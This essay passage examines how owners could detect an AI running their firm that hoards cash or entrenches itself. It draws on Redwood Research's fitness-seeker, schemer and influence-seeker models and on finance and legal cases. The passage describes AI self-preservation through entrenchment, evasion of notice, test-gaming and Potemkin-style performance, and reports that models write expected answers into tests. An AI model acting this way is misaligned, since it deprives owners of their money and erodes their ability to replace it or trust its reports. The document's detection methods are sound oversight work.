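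Formal results support this approach. In 2021 Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed that observing an agent in sufficiently different environments, or with two different levels of patience, can resolve the ambiguity about its rewards, assuming the agent chooses somewhat randomly but favors better options. Skalse and colleagues proved that combining two sources of data narrows the possibilities whenever each source can rule out something that the other can't. They added that in a single fixed environment most sources seem to leave similar possibilities open. The conventional tests share this limitation. An owner who adds acquirer returns to marginal q gets a second measure of whether the firm invests well, but it leaves much the same possibilities open as the first.

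More varied observations alone may not be enough. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) split an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the agent's goals into actions, including its mistakes. They prove that any reward function can account for any behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. If the example firm's AI refused to pay out in year six, it might be a hoarder that reasons well or a steward with a far too pessimistic forecast.

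An observer can't determine an agent's goal from its behavior just by preferring the simplest explanation. An agent that pursues a goal sensibly behaves exactly like one that has the opposite goal and always picks the worst way to achieve it. The second agent takes barely any more information to describe, because it is the first with its goal and planner reversed. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to add assumptions about the agent's goals or competence that no amount of observation could supply.

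Passed tests help owners judge whether a refusal to pay is a mistake. If a firm has earned 20% a year for ten years, its owners will find it harder to excuse the refusal as a blunder than if it had been losing money, because they will naturally assume that the AI is about as good at pursuing its aims as it is at investing. But an AI that chooses investments well may still misjudge how much cash a firm should hold. Pessimism apparently kept GPT-6.2 Astra from spending much in the MMM-Bench trial, and in a firm with a surplus, the same pessimism would look a lot like hoarding.

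### Does training for profit make hidden aims unlikely?

A developer that built an AI to run firms would presumably train it by rewarding profit, which might produce an AI that simply wants profit. Some recent work on AI motivation supports this view. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, compares three kinds of AI that would all do about equally well in training. A fitness-seeker aims at a high score or something close to it, such as developers choosing to deploy it. A schemer performs well in training to further a long-term goal of its own. The third kind has a patchwork of motives that happen to produce good performance.

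Since all three score about equally well, the scores can't determine which one emerges. But a schemer must also reason that it should pursue the score only as long as this serves its long-term goal. Training never requires this extra reasoning, so it may disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current models already do things that look like fitness-seeking, such as writing the expected answers to tests directly into their code. It also argues that many fitness-seekers could be satisfied with few resources. An AI that only wanted a good score this quarter would have little use for $619m in year ten.

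This argument, like Thorstad's, is a reason to start with less suspicion. If the owners started at 1% instead of 5%, a pass would lower their suspicion only to 0.94%. They would be right to worry less, but almost entirely because they started at a lower figure.

Much also depends on what the developer counted as profit. An AI trained in a simulation without dividends, like CEO-Bench, would get the same reward whether it had learned the steward's goal or the hoarder's. Thorstad describes an experiment with a similar flaw, in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent came to value the keys as well, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad doubts that this would happen to a modern language model, which can explain why keys without chests are pointless, and notes that many of the known cases involve very simple systems. A model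 that understands what dividends are for is probably less likely to confuse them with cash, but it might still not act on what the owners want.

A fitness-seeker could also pass the test. Redwood Research expects fitness-seekers to do well only where somebody can check, and compares their work to a Potemkin village. In a firm, such an AI might delay writing off a bad acquisition, or protect its marginal q by making only its best investments. It could therefore pass more often than an honest steward. If it passed 95% of the time, the owners' estimate of the chance that they had a fitness-seeker would rise after a pass, from 5% to 5.3%.

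Owners should worry most about what Redwood Research calls an influence-seeker, an AI that aims to stay in use. An influence-seeker running a firm would try to keep its position, and building up assets to do so would be self-serving accumulation as defined here. Owners could select for such an AI by accident. If they replaced every AI that visibly chased its score at their expense, they might end up with a steward, or with an AI that had learned to avoid notice.

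Redwood Research also warns that an AI's motives may change while it works, particularly if it has a large, open-ended task or can pass notes to other copies of itself. Running a company for ten years would involve both. Redwood calls its analysis speculative, and nobody has observed such a change in an AI running a profitable firm.

### Firms without ordinary owners

Some large, profitable companies already have controllers who answer to no ordinary owners. An industrial foundation is a nonprofit body that controls a business, usually because the founder gave it the shares late in life. Its directors typically choose their own successors and receive fixed pay, and no shareholder can vote them out. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) includes Carlsberg, Novo Nordisk, Bosch and Ikea among its examples. Foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest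 corporations.

Hansmann and Thomsen report that Danish foundation-owned companies on average earn roughly the same returns as comparable companies with ordinary owners and have a similar Tobin's q, although simple versions of the theory behind the conventional tests predict that they should do badly. The comparison may make foundation-owned companies look better than they are. Foreign buyers often acquire the most profitable of the other Danish companies, which then drop out of the data, while foundations generally refuse to sell. Foundation-owned companies may also be short of capital and fund only their best projects, which would raise their average return without maximising their total profit. The larger foundation-owned companies do better than similar companies, and the smaller ones do worse.

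The international evidence is mixed but broadly similar. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (Thomsen 2018) reviews a study that used marginal q to compare 26 listed Swedish companies. Those with a large foundation shareholder did better than companies with dispersed owners and about as well as those with other large shareholders. One German study found that foundation-owned firms had a significantly lower return on equity. Another study compared Danish firms that switched to foundation ownership with similar firms that didn't, and found that switching had no significant effect on performance. This study is probably the most useful for judging cause and effect, because it follows the same firms before and after the change.

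Hansmann and Thomsen consider several explanations for these results and reject most of them. Monopoly is unlikely, since the companies work in many industries and sell more abroad than other Danish firms do. The directors don't seem to be building careers, as their average age is 64. Few directors are known to have enriched themselves through private deals with the company, although such deals are hard to observe.

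The two economists then scored 110 foundation-owned companies on how much their governance encourages the foundation's directors to think like owners, and the higher-scoring companies performed better. They suspect that the directors come to identify with the task the founder gave them, but they can't distinguish this in their data from the simpler possibility that the company's managers find such boards harder to win over.

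A firm can perform well without pressure from owners, and its directors may be doing just what the founder asked. High returns under weak oversight therefore don't prove that an AI running a firm is serving itself. An AI might carry out its assigned role as faithfully as the directors of Danish foundations do, but their record is little evidence that it will. Those directors are people with reputations and legal duties, their foundations must publish audited accounts, and a regulator can replace them for gross violations.

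The foundations also differ from Jensen's managers in that their companies grow slowly. Between 2000 and 2012, Danish foundation-owned companies grew by 4.8% a year and other companies by 6.7%. Thomsen suggests that foundations avoid borrowing or issuing shares to pay for acquisitions because this could weaken their control. An AI that cared more about control than size might do the same. It would then pass a test for overinvestment even though it invested too little.

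Whether a foundation that keeps its profits is failing anyone depends on whom it is meant to serve. The charter of the Hempel Foundation, which Hansmann and Thomsen call typical, puts the continuation and development of the business first and supports charity from the profits once that aim is secure. A board that reinvested heavily would be following that charter. In 1969, however, the US Congress limited American foundations and their associates to 20% of a company's voting shares. According to the official explanation that Thomsen quotes, some foundations had become so absorbed in their businesses' success that they neglected the charitable work they existed to do. One critic replied that foundations need cash for their own expenses and so have reason to want dividends. Studies of profitability can't settle that argument, because a company's profit for the year is the same whether it keeps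 the money or passes it on.

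## Measuring what reaches the owners

The example firm's 20% returns are worth something to its owners only if they can eventually spend the money. Economists have argued for decades about how much a firm's payouts matter. Their debate is useful here because it distinguishes paying late from never paying, which an owner could easily confuse.

### The dispute over dividends

In 1961 the economists Merton Miller and Franco Modigliani argued that a firm's dividend policy does not affect its value. Douglas Diamond explains the reasoning in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Merton Miller Remains Misunderstood* (2015). If a firm's profits and investments are fixed, it can pay a bigger dividend only by raising the money elsewhere, for instance by selling new shares. The existing shareholders then have more cash but own less of the firm. In a perfect market without taxes, the two effects cancel out.

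DeAngelo and DeAngelo (2006), in *The irrelevance of the MM dividend irrelevance theorem*, objected that these assumptions force the firm to pay out all its free cash flow in every period, so it can never keep the cash. If it could, a manager could make every good investment available and still leave the owners with nothing. The DeAngelos therefore wanted to add a payout rule to the usual rule of choosing projects that are worth more than they cost. Under the added rule, the firm must also distribute the value that the projects produce.

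Magni (2009), in *Relevance or irrelevance of retention for dividend policy irrelevance*, replied that keeping cash does no harm in itself. Let aₜ be the firm's free cash flow in year t and dₜ its dividend, and let hₜ = dₜ − aₜ, which is negative when the firm keeps some of the cash. Magni proves that payout policy makes no difference to the owners if and only if

h₁ / (1 + ρ) + h₂ / (1 + ρ)² + … + hₙ / (1 + ρ)ⁿ = 0

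where ρ is the cost of capital and n is the year in which the firm liquidates. A firm that withholds $10m in year one, with a 10% cost of capital, must pay an extra $11m in year two. If it does, the owners have lost nothing by waiting.

The disagreement is partly about words. Diamond thinks the DeAngelos only restated the original theorem, since Miller and Modigliani would have called hoarding cash an investment decision. Magni agrees with the DeAngelos that managers with their own aims may break the condition, and that they have the most control over the owners' wealth when they retain money. But the example firm has no liquidation date, as Magni's does, so nothing in its accounts guarantees that the last term of the equation will ever arrive.

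The timing of payouts matters much less than the total. DeAngelo and Karpoff (2026), in *MM, Coase, and Corporate Finance*, point out that a firm can invest today's cash at its cost of capital and pay out the proceeds later without hurting anyone. Over its life, though, it must distribute the full present value of its free cash flow. The example firm has no free cash flow yet, so this theory allows it to go ten years without paying a dividend.

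Owners can sell shares to get cash sooner, but DeAngelo and Karpoff explain that this cannot make up for a firm that never pays in full, because buyers will pay only for what they expect to receive. If buyers expected to recover 40% of the example firm's $200m value, all the shares together would fetch $80m. An owner could get more by selling to someone more trusting, but that buyer would then bear the loss.

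In *Some Fallacies in Corporate Finance*, Aivazian and Callen (2023) argue that the DeAngelos' claim fails in a world without frictions. If contracts cost nothing to make and enforce, somebody would take over a firm that hoarded cash and pay the cash out. DeAngelo and Karpoff accept this argument, but it depends on a buyer being able to displace whoever controls the cash, which would need checking if an AI were in charge.

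### The share that owners can recover

The $619m that the example firm would have after ten years is worth $239m today at a 10% cost of capital (619 / 1.1¹⁰). Let p be the share that the owners can recover. They do better than they would have done by investing their $100m elsewhere only if

p × $239m > $100m

which means that p must exceed about 42%. This is the 58% break-even chance of total loss from earlier, applied to a certain partial loss.

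When returns are high, the AI can therefore keep a lot for itself and the investment can still be worthwhile for the owners. If the firm earned only 10%, the owners would need to recover everything to break even. At 20%, they could recover 60% and, in today's money, still be $43m better off than if they had invested elsewhere, while about $95m stayed out of their reach. Owners can use the 42% threshold to judge whether the investment was worth making, but not whether the AI is serving them.

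The threshold also falls over time, to 65% after five years and 18% after twenty. An AI could truthfully tell its owners that they would come out ahead in year twenty even if they got back only a fifth of the assets. But owners who could take their money now should compare what they could recover today with what they could recover next year. At these rates, waiting another year pays only if p falls by less than a twelfth of its current level. If they could recover 90% today and expected to recover 80% next year, they should take the money now, even though the firm is still earning 20%.

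Owners have to estimate p. They can set a rough lower limit by valuing what they could sell or withdraw without the AI's help, such as bank balances in their own name, land and listed securities. Whether they can get the rest depends on the AI's cooperation, or on their ability to run the business without it.

A share price reflects investors' estimate of p, so marginal q can detect some hoarding. The example firm's $20m investment adds $40m of value if investors expect to receive all of it. If they expect to receive 60%, it adds $24m and marginal q is 1.2. At 40%, marginal q is 0.8 and the firm fails the test.

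A sudden loss of confidence would sharply lower marginal q, but only in the year it happened. Suppose investors trusted the firm completely at the start of the year, when it was worth $200m, but by the end expected to recover only 60% of its value. The firm would then be worth $144m instead of $240m, and marginal q for the year would be −2.8. If investors' opinion then stayed the same, marginal q would be 1.2 in every later year. An analyst whose data began after the fall would see the firm pass every year, even though investors expected never to recover 40% of its value.

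If the AI kept investors' confidence for nine years, marginal q would be 2 throughout. A private firm has no share price, so its owners need another way to find out whether they will get the money when they ask for it.

### Asking for the money

The simplest way to measure what reaches the owners is to ask, but they should first write down a payout schedule, ideally before the AI takes over. It should include dates, amounts and the conditions under which the AI may postpone a payment. Under such a schedule, the example firm might pay nothing for five years and then pay out whatever it can't invest at more than 10%. Without a schedule, the AI can justify each delay separately, and when the firm earns 20% returns, there will nearly always be a good case for delay.

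The owners then make an unscheduled request for money, say $5m at the end of year three, with 30 days' notice. This tests whether the money is available when the owners want it, because the AI can't prepare years ahead as it can for a scheduled payment.

The test costs the owners about $8m by year ten, because the $5m would have grown to $17.9m inside the firm but would grow to only $9.7m outside it. That is much less than the expected loss of $29m from a possible hoarder. The owners could reduce the cost to about $40,000 in lost returns, before any tax on the dividend, by returning the money after a month. But they shouldn't return it every time, or the AI may learn that it will always get the money back.

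They should keep a record of what happens, including any innocent explanation.

| What to record | A worrying result | A possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The payment date slips more than once | The cash was in an account with a notice period |
| Amount | The AI pays part and promises the rest | A loan agreement limits dividends |
| Reasons | New projects appear after the request | A real opportunity came up that month |
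| Side effects | The AI commits the remaining cash to long contracts | A supplier had set a deadline |

An objection alone isn't worrying. A steward ought to tell the owners, perhaps forcefully, that taking out $5m will cost them $8m by year ten, but it should then pay them. The owners should be more concerned if the AI agrees at once and the money doesn't arrive.

The most useful check is to compare the AI's reasons for keeping cash with the firm's projects. If it says it needs the cash for a factory, there should be a site, a supplier's quotation and a forecast return, all dated before the request. The date matters more than the detail, because an AI can write a convincing 50-page plan in minutes. The owners should also check a year later whether the firm built the factory.

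A good reason for holding cash should also come with a condition that would end it. Microsoft held a large cash reserve in the early 2000s in case it lost lawsuits. In July 2004, after settling many of its legal uncertainties, it announced that it would distribute $75bn over four years. DeAngelo, DeAngelo and Skinner (2008), in *Corporate Payout Policy*, treat this as a case of a company working out what it needed and paying out the rest. If the example firm's AI said that it was holding cash against a lawsuit, the owners could ask about the cash again when the lawsuit ended, but a reserve for unspecified "uncertainty" would give them no such point for review.

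Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of AIs that serve their owners would pay one moderate request in full and on time, as would 60% of self-serving AIs. Paying in full and on time has a likelihood ratio of 0.67 and lowers a 5% suspicion to 3.4%. Failure to do so has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises it to 17%. Both results change the owners' suspicion more than the conventional tests did, where the ratios were 0.94 and 1.5, but neither would be conclusive.

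### The Dodge brothers' request

A famous American lawsuit began with a request of this kind. John and Horace Dodge owned a tenth of the Ford Motor Company, and Henry Ford owned 58%. The company made about $60m in the year to July 1916 and held nearly $54m in cash and bonds. It had paid $41m in special dividends between 1911 and 1915, but Ford now intended to put almost all the profits back into the business and pay only the regular dividend of $1.2m a year.

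In September 1916 the Dodges wrote to ask for at least half of the cash surplus. Ford's son Edsel replied twelve days later that a larger dividend would be unwise, given the company's plans to expand. The Dodges asked what the plans were, received no answer and sued on 2 November. The same day, the board approved $11.3m for a smelting works. On the record suggested above, the company would have scored badly for delay and side effects but better for its reasons, since its executives had agreed in 1915 on a general plan to double the factory and had made it public that December.

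In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919), the Michigan Supreme Court treated the expansion and the dividend as separate questions. The judges refused to stop the expansion, saying that they were "not business experts" and that the company's record was evidence of capable management. They then assumed the expansion was in the shareholders' interests and asked whether it justified withholding the cash. Paying for all the planned spending at once would have taken $24.2m and left nearly $30m, and more cash was coming in every day. The court upheld an order to pay a $19.3m dividend.

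The judges could therefore order a payout without finding that Ford's investments had destroyed value. They also considered Ford's motives, and found that a wish to share the company's gains with the public had influenced its policy. Their declaration that a business corporation exists primarily for its stockholders' profit made the case famous, but Rhee (2023) calls it gratuitous. The subtraction is probably more useful to an owner than that declaration, and it requires only the firm's cash, its expected income and a list of what it has actually committed to spend.

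Even after this subtraction, a growing firm's reserve can be mistaken for a surplus. Roe (2021), in *Dodge v. Ford*, argues that Ford needed its cash. The company was growing very fast, had raised its workers' pay to $5 a day and was about to build a factory complex at River Rouge for hundreds of millions of dollars. Roe calculates that if Ford had continued to distribute 66% of its profits, as it did in 1915, it would have had about $0.3m in cash in 1917 instead of $45m. Roe concedes that this exaggerates the danger, since a court would presumably have stopped ordering dividends as the cash ran down. The company could also have borrowed, though Henry Ford disliked borrowing. But it did run out of cash in 1920, so the judges may have made this mistake.

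Roe also doubts that Ford's real motive was the one he gave in court, doing good for workers and customers. In Roe's view, the high wages and the new factory were mainly ways to protect a very profitable monopoly, and admitting this would have angered workers and car buyers. If so, Ford had a good business reason for keeping the money but gave the court a worse one. Owners who judged an AI only by its explanations could likewise object when it keeps money for good business reasons, or approve when it doesn't have any.

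The Dodges' victory was also slow and small. The final ruling came more than two years after their letter, and their tenth of the dividend was about $1.9m. They had claimed that their shares were worth at least $50m, but the company was private, so they had no market to sell them in. They offered the shares to Ford for $35m early in the dispute and eventually accepted $25m. Such claims are also hard to win. The Michigan judges quoted the rule that directors decide on dividends unless they act fraudulently, in bad faith or in abuse of their discretion, and a court would have little reason to overrule an AI that was earning 20% on its investments.

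### Taxing profits that a business doesn't need

US tax law has a similar test for hoarding, with a different purpose. Shareholders can put off tax on dividends by leaving profits in their company, and the IRS, the US tax authority, describes the accumulated earnings tax as a way to make companies distribute profits they don't need so that shareholders pay tax on them. The Internal Revenue Code's *Imposition of Accumulated Earnings Tax*, in a text updated in April 2026, sets the rate at 20%, on top of ordinary corporate tax. Under the definition that Tax Notes reproduces, the tax applies to the year's adjusted taxable income minus dividends paid and a credit for earnings kept for the reasonable needs of the business. Most companies can accumulate $250,000 without justifying it.

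To show that it needs the money it keeps, a company must have "specific, definite, and feasible plans" for it, according to The Tax Adviser's *A resurgence of the accumulated earnings tax*. The article advises companies to document their plans as they make them instead of waiting for a tax examination. Courts assess each plan separately. In the 1979 case *Doug-Long, Inc. v. Commissioner*, the US Tax Court considered separately whether a company needed money for extra fuel stocks, a truck repair building, an extension to a property it leased to the Postal Service, equipment to capture petrol vapour and the purchase of a customer's mortgage debt. An owner could assess an AI's reasons for keeping money in the same way, so that a good project doesn't justify keeping money for weak ones.

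A company also needs cash for daily operations. The usual estimate is the Bardahl formula, which takes its name from two tax cases of the 1960s and measures the cost of running the business for one operating cycle. The IRS's *Examination of Returns, Certain Technical Issues* (2023) still refers its examiners to a worksheet for it. A simple version is

working capital needed = yearly operating costs × (days in stock + days until customers pay − days until suppliers need paying) / 365

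Suppose the example firm has operating costs of $60m a year, holds its goods for 60 days, waits 45 days for customers to pay and pays its own suppliers after 30 days. Its cycle is 75 days, so it needs about $12.3m to cover operating costs for one cycle. If it began the year with no spare cash, earned $20m after tax and left all of it in the bank with no plans for using it, it could justify keeping $12.3m. It would owe about $1.5m in accumulated earnings tax on the other $7.7m.

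If the firm instead spent the $20m on well-documented projects that earned 20%, it would probably owe nothing. The tax targets idle money, and a competent self-serving AI would have no reason to leave money idle. The law also presumes that shareholders want the company to hoard, so suspicion falls on the owners. A penalty would go to the government and leave the owners with less to recover. The tax is therefore useful to owners mainly as a source of methods, and less so as a remedy.

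The tax rules don't treat a large surplus as proof of a bad motive, either. Under the regulations (IRS, 2004), a company's record of distributions counts as evidence, but an accumulation beyond its reasonable needs is "not absolutely conclusive", so the company can still try to show that it wasn't helping its shareholders avoid tax.

### Excess endowments

Nonprofits have no shareholders to demand dividends, so they give some idea of what managers do with a surplus that nobody can claim. In 2006 the accounting researchers John Core, Wayne Guay and Rodrigo Verdi studied nonprofits whose endowments were larger than their activities seemed to require. They considered three explanations: the nonprofits were saving for growth, they had better oversight and so could safely hold more, or their managers were serving themselves.

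Most of the excess endowments lasted for years, and the organisations that held them did not later expand their programmes or investments faster than others. They spent less on their charitable work and paid their chief executives, officers and directors more. The researchers concluded that managers' self-interest fitted this pattern best.

The owners of the example firm could use the same check on growth. If the AI says it's saving for an expansion, the expansion should eventually follow. They could not rely on executive pay as a warning sign, because the AI isn't paid. The comparison works better for a firm that holds idle cash than for one like the example firm, which reinvests everything and really is growing at 20% a year.

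### When paying nothing is right

The most likely mistake with payout evidence is to suspect a young firm that is behaving sensibly. DeAngelo, DeAngelo and Skinner note that growing firms often have more good projects than their own cash can fund, so they should keep what they earn. Fischer Black's 1976 essay *Dividend Puzzle* suggests that a company that pays no dividends may be showing confidence in its investments. Owners who insisted on early dividends for reassurance would give up the 20% returns such a firm could earn on that money.

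One rough guide to when payouts should begin is the share of a firm's equity that comes from retained profits instead of shareholders' money put into the firm. DeAngelo, DeAngelo and Stulz (2004), in *Dividend Policy, Agency Costs, and Earned Equity*, found that almost no listed US industrial firms paid dividends when this share was close to zero, and that a high proportion did when it was large. The relation held after they controlled for size, profitability, growth and other factors. They also calculated that the 25 largest long-standing payers of 2002 would have held $1.8 trillion in cash instead of $160 billion if they had paid no dividends.

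Retained profits make up 17% of the example firm's equity after one year and 84% after ten. Paying its owners nothing would be normal at first but would become steadily more unusual. Even in year ten it wouldn't prove much, because few of the firms in that study can have had a decade of unlimited projects returning 20%. But it would give the owners a good reason to make an unscheduled request, if they hadn't already.

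### When dividends buy time

The opposite mistake is to trust a firm because it pays. DeAngelo, DeAngelo and Skinner discuss a "sleeping dogs" theory, in which dividends serve to pacify stockholders. A patient self-serving AI might reason in the same way and treat a steady dividend as the price of being left alone. The price could be quite low. If the example firm pays out a fixed share of its earnings every year and reinvests the rest at 20%, the results after ten years are:

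| Share of earnings paid out | Value today of ten years of dividends | Capital still in the firm |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $619m |
| 10% | $25m | $523m |
| 50% | $91m | $259m |
| All | $123m | $100m |

If the AI paid out a tenth of its earnings, the dividend would rise by 18% every year and the AI would still keep 85% of the capital it would have had by paying nothing. Even if it paid out half, the owners would receive less in today's money than the $100m they put in, and the AI would control $259m. In both cases, an owner who looked only at the dividend record would see payments that arrived on time and grew for ten years.

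Owners should therefore add up what they have received, in today's money, and compare it with their original stake and with what remains in the firm. They should also vary the size of their requests. An AI that is stalling can afford to pay $5m out of several hundred million, so a prompt payment of that size is little evidence that the owners could get the rest. A request for $150m in year ten would be a better test, but a steward might need months to meet it without selling good businesses cheaply. The owners would have to allow that time, and a self-serving AI could use it to make the money harder to recover.

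## Checking whether the owners can replace the AI

Owners whose AI will not pay out on request can still try to put someone else in charge. How much they recover that way depends on what the business would earn under a replacement. An AI trying to keep its position could lower those earnings over many years, without making a bad investment, by building a firm that only it can run well. Economists call making oneself costly to replace "entrenchment".

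### A model of entrenchment

In *Management Entrenchment*, Shleifer and Vishny (1989) modelled a manager who spends the owners' money on projects that suit the manager's own abilities. They leave open whether the manager ultimately wants wealth, fame or perks, and ask how any manager would get into a position to pursue them. The model can therefore apply to an AI whose aims nobody knows, as long as having the job helps it pursue them.

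The manager has ability αₘ at running some line of business, and the best available replacement has a lower ability, αᵣ. An investment of I generates profits with a present value of B(I) for each unit of ability. B rises with I, but by less and less. If a unit of investment costs p, the firm's value under the manager, before the manager's pay, is

V = αₘB(I) − pI

The investment is irreversible. For simplicity, the economists assume that nobody can resell the assets at any price, so a replacement who would have invested less has to take over whatever is there. The board then decides whether to keep the manager. It ignores the money already spent and compares profits under the two candidates, and the manager's pay depends on the gap:

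pay = f[(αₘ − αᵣ)B(I)]

Pay rises with the gap, but the slope f′ is less than one, so the manager gets only part of each extra dollar. "Pay" covers anything the manager can negotiate from the board, including pet projects that the board knows are wasteful. For an AI, it could include the freedom to put off a payout. A lenient board will also keep a manager who is somewhat worse than the alternative. The manager's pay falls to zero only when the shortfall exceeds what the board tolerates.

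The investment that maximises the firm's value satisfies

αₘB′(I) = p

where B′(I) is the extra profit, per unit of ability, from investing a little more. A manager who owns a fraction β of the firm prefers the investment that satisfies

β[αₘB′(I) − p] + (1 − β)f′B′(I)(αₘ − αᵣ) = 0

The first term is the effect of further investment on the value of the manager's shares, and the second is the gain in pay. At the value-maximising investment, the first term is zero and the second is still positive, so the manager keeps investing until the loss on the shares from investing more cancels the gain in pay.

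Suppose the abilities are 1.2 and 1.0, B(I) is 20√I, a unit of investment costs 1, and β and f′ are both 0.05. In millions of dollars, the results are:

| | Maximises firm value | Manager's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | 144 | 193 |
| Profits under the manager (present value) | 288 | 334 |
| Firm value after the cost of investment | 144 | 140 |
| Profits under a replacement (present value) | 240 | 278 |
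| Gap between manager and replacement | 48 | 56 |

The manager has overinvested by $49m, yet firm value has fallen by less than 3%. The investment as a whole is worth 1.73 times what it cost, so a marginal q calculated on all of it would pass easily. Only the last $49m destroyed value, because it brought in about $46m. The manager gains less than $0.2m, and the other owners lose roughly $20 for every dollar of that gain. Shleifer and Vishny warn that pursuing fairly small gains can cause large distortions of this kind.

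An AI owns no shares, but one with long-term goals would still care about the firm's value, and β can stand for the weight it puts on that value. If β is zero, the first term disappears, and because the second term is always positive, the AI would invest every dollar it could get until somebody stopped it. If β is 0.5, the AI invests $146m and wastes only about $10,000. A competent self-serving AI would therefore hardly overinvest, and would have to entrench itself through its choice of projects.

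### Choosing the project that only the AI can run

Shleifer and Vishny point out that owners can lose even when the manager's favoured project is as valuable as the alternatives, because it gives the manager more power in later bargaining. Suppose the example firm's AI can spend this year's $20m on either of two projects, and would earn $4m a year from whichever it chose. One is a group of ordinary warehouses, from which a replacement could earn $3.8m a year. The other is a trading network that depends on the AI's own software, from which a replacement could earn only $1m.

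| | Warehouses | Trading network |
|---|---|---|
| Value under the AI | $40m | $40m |
| Marginal q | 2 | 2 |
| Value under a replacement | $38m | $10m |
| Owners' loss from replacing the AI | $2m | $30m |

Every conventional test gives the same result whether the AI picks the network or the warehouses. But if it picks the network, the owners would be slightly better off keeping the AI than dismissing it, even if they discovered that it was diverting $2.9m a year from the network.

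Growth has a similar effect, because the manager's advantage applies to more capital. If the AI earns 20% and a replacement would earn 15% on the same assets, replacing the AI costs the owners $5m a year when the firm has $100m of capital and about $31m a year when it has $619m. A good steward would cause the same increase, so the owners should track this cost as a share of the firm's profit under the AI, which is 25% in both cases. If that share rises, something other than size is making the AI harder to replace.

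### What would tie a firm to its AI

Shleifer and Vishny give the example of a secretary who designs a filing system that nobody else can follow. An AI could do this on a much larger scale, since it might write most of the firm's software and keep most of its records. It could also do this innocently, if nobody reads the code or asks for an explanation of it. The owners can check for this by giving a different AI model the official documentation for one working program and asking it to make a small change to the program.

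Unwritten agreements are harder to find. A supplier might give the example firm a discount because the AI has always paid within three days, even though no contract mentions the discount. Shleifer and Vishny argue that managers have a reason to prefer such agreements, because a written contract stays with the firm while an unwritten one may depend on the manager's personal reputation. Their example is the film-maker Steven Spielberg, who threatened to stop making films with Warner if his friend Steve Ross, its chief executive, left. An auditor could compare the prices and terms the firm gets with those in its contracts, and ask the other party about any difference.

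The AI may also use separate agents to deal with individual customers, each keeping long records of past conversations. In the economists' model, hiring people does little to entrench a manager, because a successor can dismiss them. A successor could shut down the agents just as easily, but might lose the information in their records. The owners should keep their own copy of those records in a form that other software can read.

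Finally, the firm may depend on a particular model even if its AI has done nothing to cause this. Engineers write instructions, tools and tests to suit the current model's behavior, and all of these may need changing when the owners replace it.

### How hard companies find it to swap models

Companies already have some experience of this last kind of dependence. IBM's *Limited Control and Rising Dependencies Leave Enterprises Exposed* (2026) surveyed 1,000 senior executives between February and April. Of these, 71% said it would be difficult to switch their main AI supplier or model, and 91% did not fully understand what their organisation depended on. IBM sells services that address this problem, so it has an interest in reporting alarming figures.

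Using several suppliers doesn't seem to make the AI easier to replace. A firm can use five models and still have no substitute for the one that sets its prices. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, which draws on data from more than a thousand of its customers, describes teams that now manage many models. In IBM's survey, 73% described their set-up as intentionally multi-supplier, and nearly the same share expected switching to be hard.

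Reports from companies that have switched models are more useful than executives' expectations. In October 2026, VentureBeat surveyed people working on AI projects at companies with at least 100 employees, and Playtech.ro's *Companiile descoperă că schimbarea unui model AI nu se face cu un* reports the results. In the previous 12 months, 47% had replaced the model inside a working system and kept the rest. Of these, 70% needed at least several weeks of extra engineering, 36% needed more than a month, and 13% found the change almost effortless. The new model did at least as well as the old one in 55% of cases. In the others, performance fell, or the company had to rebuild part of the application or went back to the old model.

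The US Defense Department had to make the same kind of change on a larger scale. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a six-month deadline for removing Claude. Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, had already warned Hegseth how much the department depended on a supplier for which it had no alternative. Fortune (2026) quotes Michael calling this "a whoa moment" for the leadership.

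When the Pentagon moved to stop using Claude, replacing the model itself was apparently easier than replacing what had been built around it. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir, whose Maven system analyses military intelligence, called swapping the model "simple". But Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reports that Maven also relied on prompts and workflows that people had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One contractor's chief executive thought certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months, and some staff went back to doing by hand in Excel what Claude had done for them.

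The change took longer than planned but less time than that. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael said in September that the transfer was about 90% complete and that Maven had moved months earlier. But *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, cites people familiar with the matter who said the department was still using Claude for intelligence and military operations the week before it announced in October that it had stopped.

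Military security rules slow any change of software, so a private firm could probably switch faster. But a former Pentagon official told Scientific American that Claude was working more like a chatbot on top of existing systems than as a manager. An AI that had written a firm's software and negotiated its contracts for ten years would be much more deeply involved in the firm. The department also discovered its dependence through a dispute, when it had little time to prepare. The owners of an AI-run firm can discover theirs earlier by trying a replacement on part of the business.

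### Running a replacement trial

Suppose the example firm has 40 similar branches, each earning $500,000 a year. The owners choose ten at random and, for a year, hand five to a different company's model and five to a fresh copy of the AI's own model. Both get the firm's official records but none of the AI's private notes or memory. The fresh copy should be about as skilled as the incumbent, which owners couldn't assume of a human manager's replacement. If the copy earns less, the incumbent probably has information that isn't in the records.

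| Who runs the branch | Information available | Profit per branch |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | Official records, private notes and memory | $500,000 |
| A fresh copy of the same model | Official records | $400,000 |
| A different model | Official records | $350,000 |

These results put the cost of replacing the AI at $150,000 a branch. About $100,000 of that comes from undocumented dependence, which the AI could remove by documenting its work, and $50,000 comes from its greater skill. The different model earns 70% of what the AI does, so the owners could recover roughly 70% of the firm's value by replacing the AI, well above the 42% they needed to justify leaving their money in for ten years.

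The trial costs $1.25m in lost profit, or about 6% of the year's earnings, and its results would be noisy. If luck moves a typical branch's annual profit by $100,000 in either direction, the margin of error on the undocumented part is about $97,000, so the $100,000 estimate is only just distinguishable from zero. The margin of error on the skill part is about $126,000, and the owners would need seven years of trials, or many more branches, to be confident that a $50,000 difference was real.

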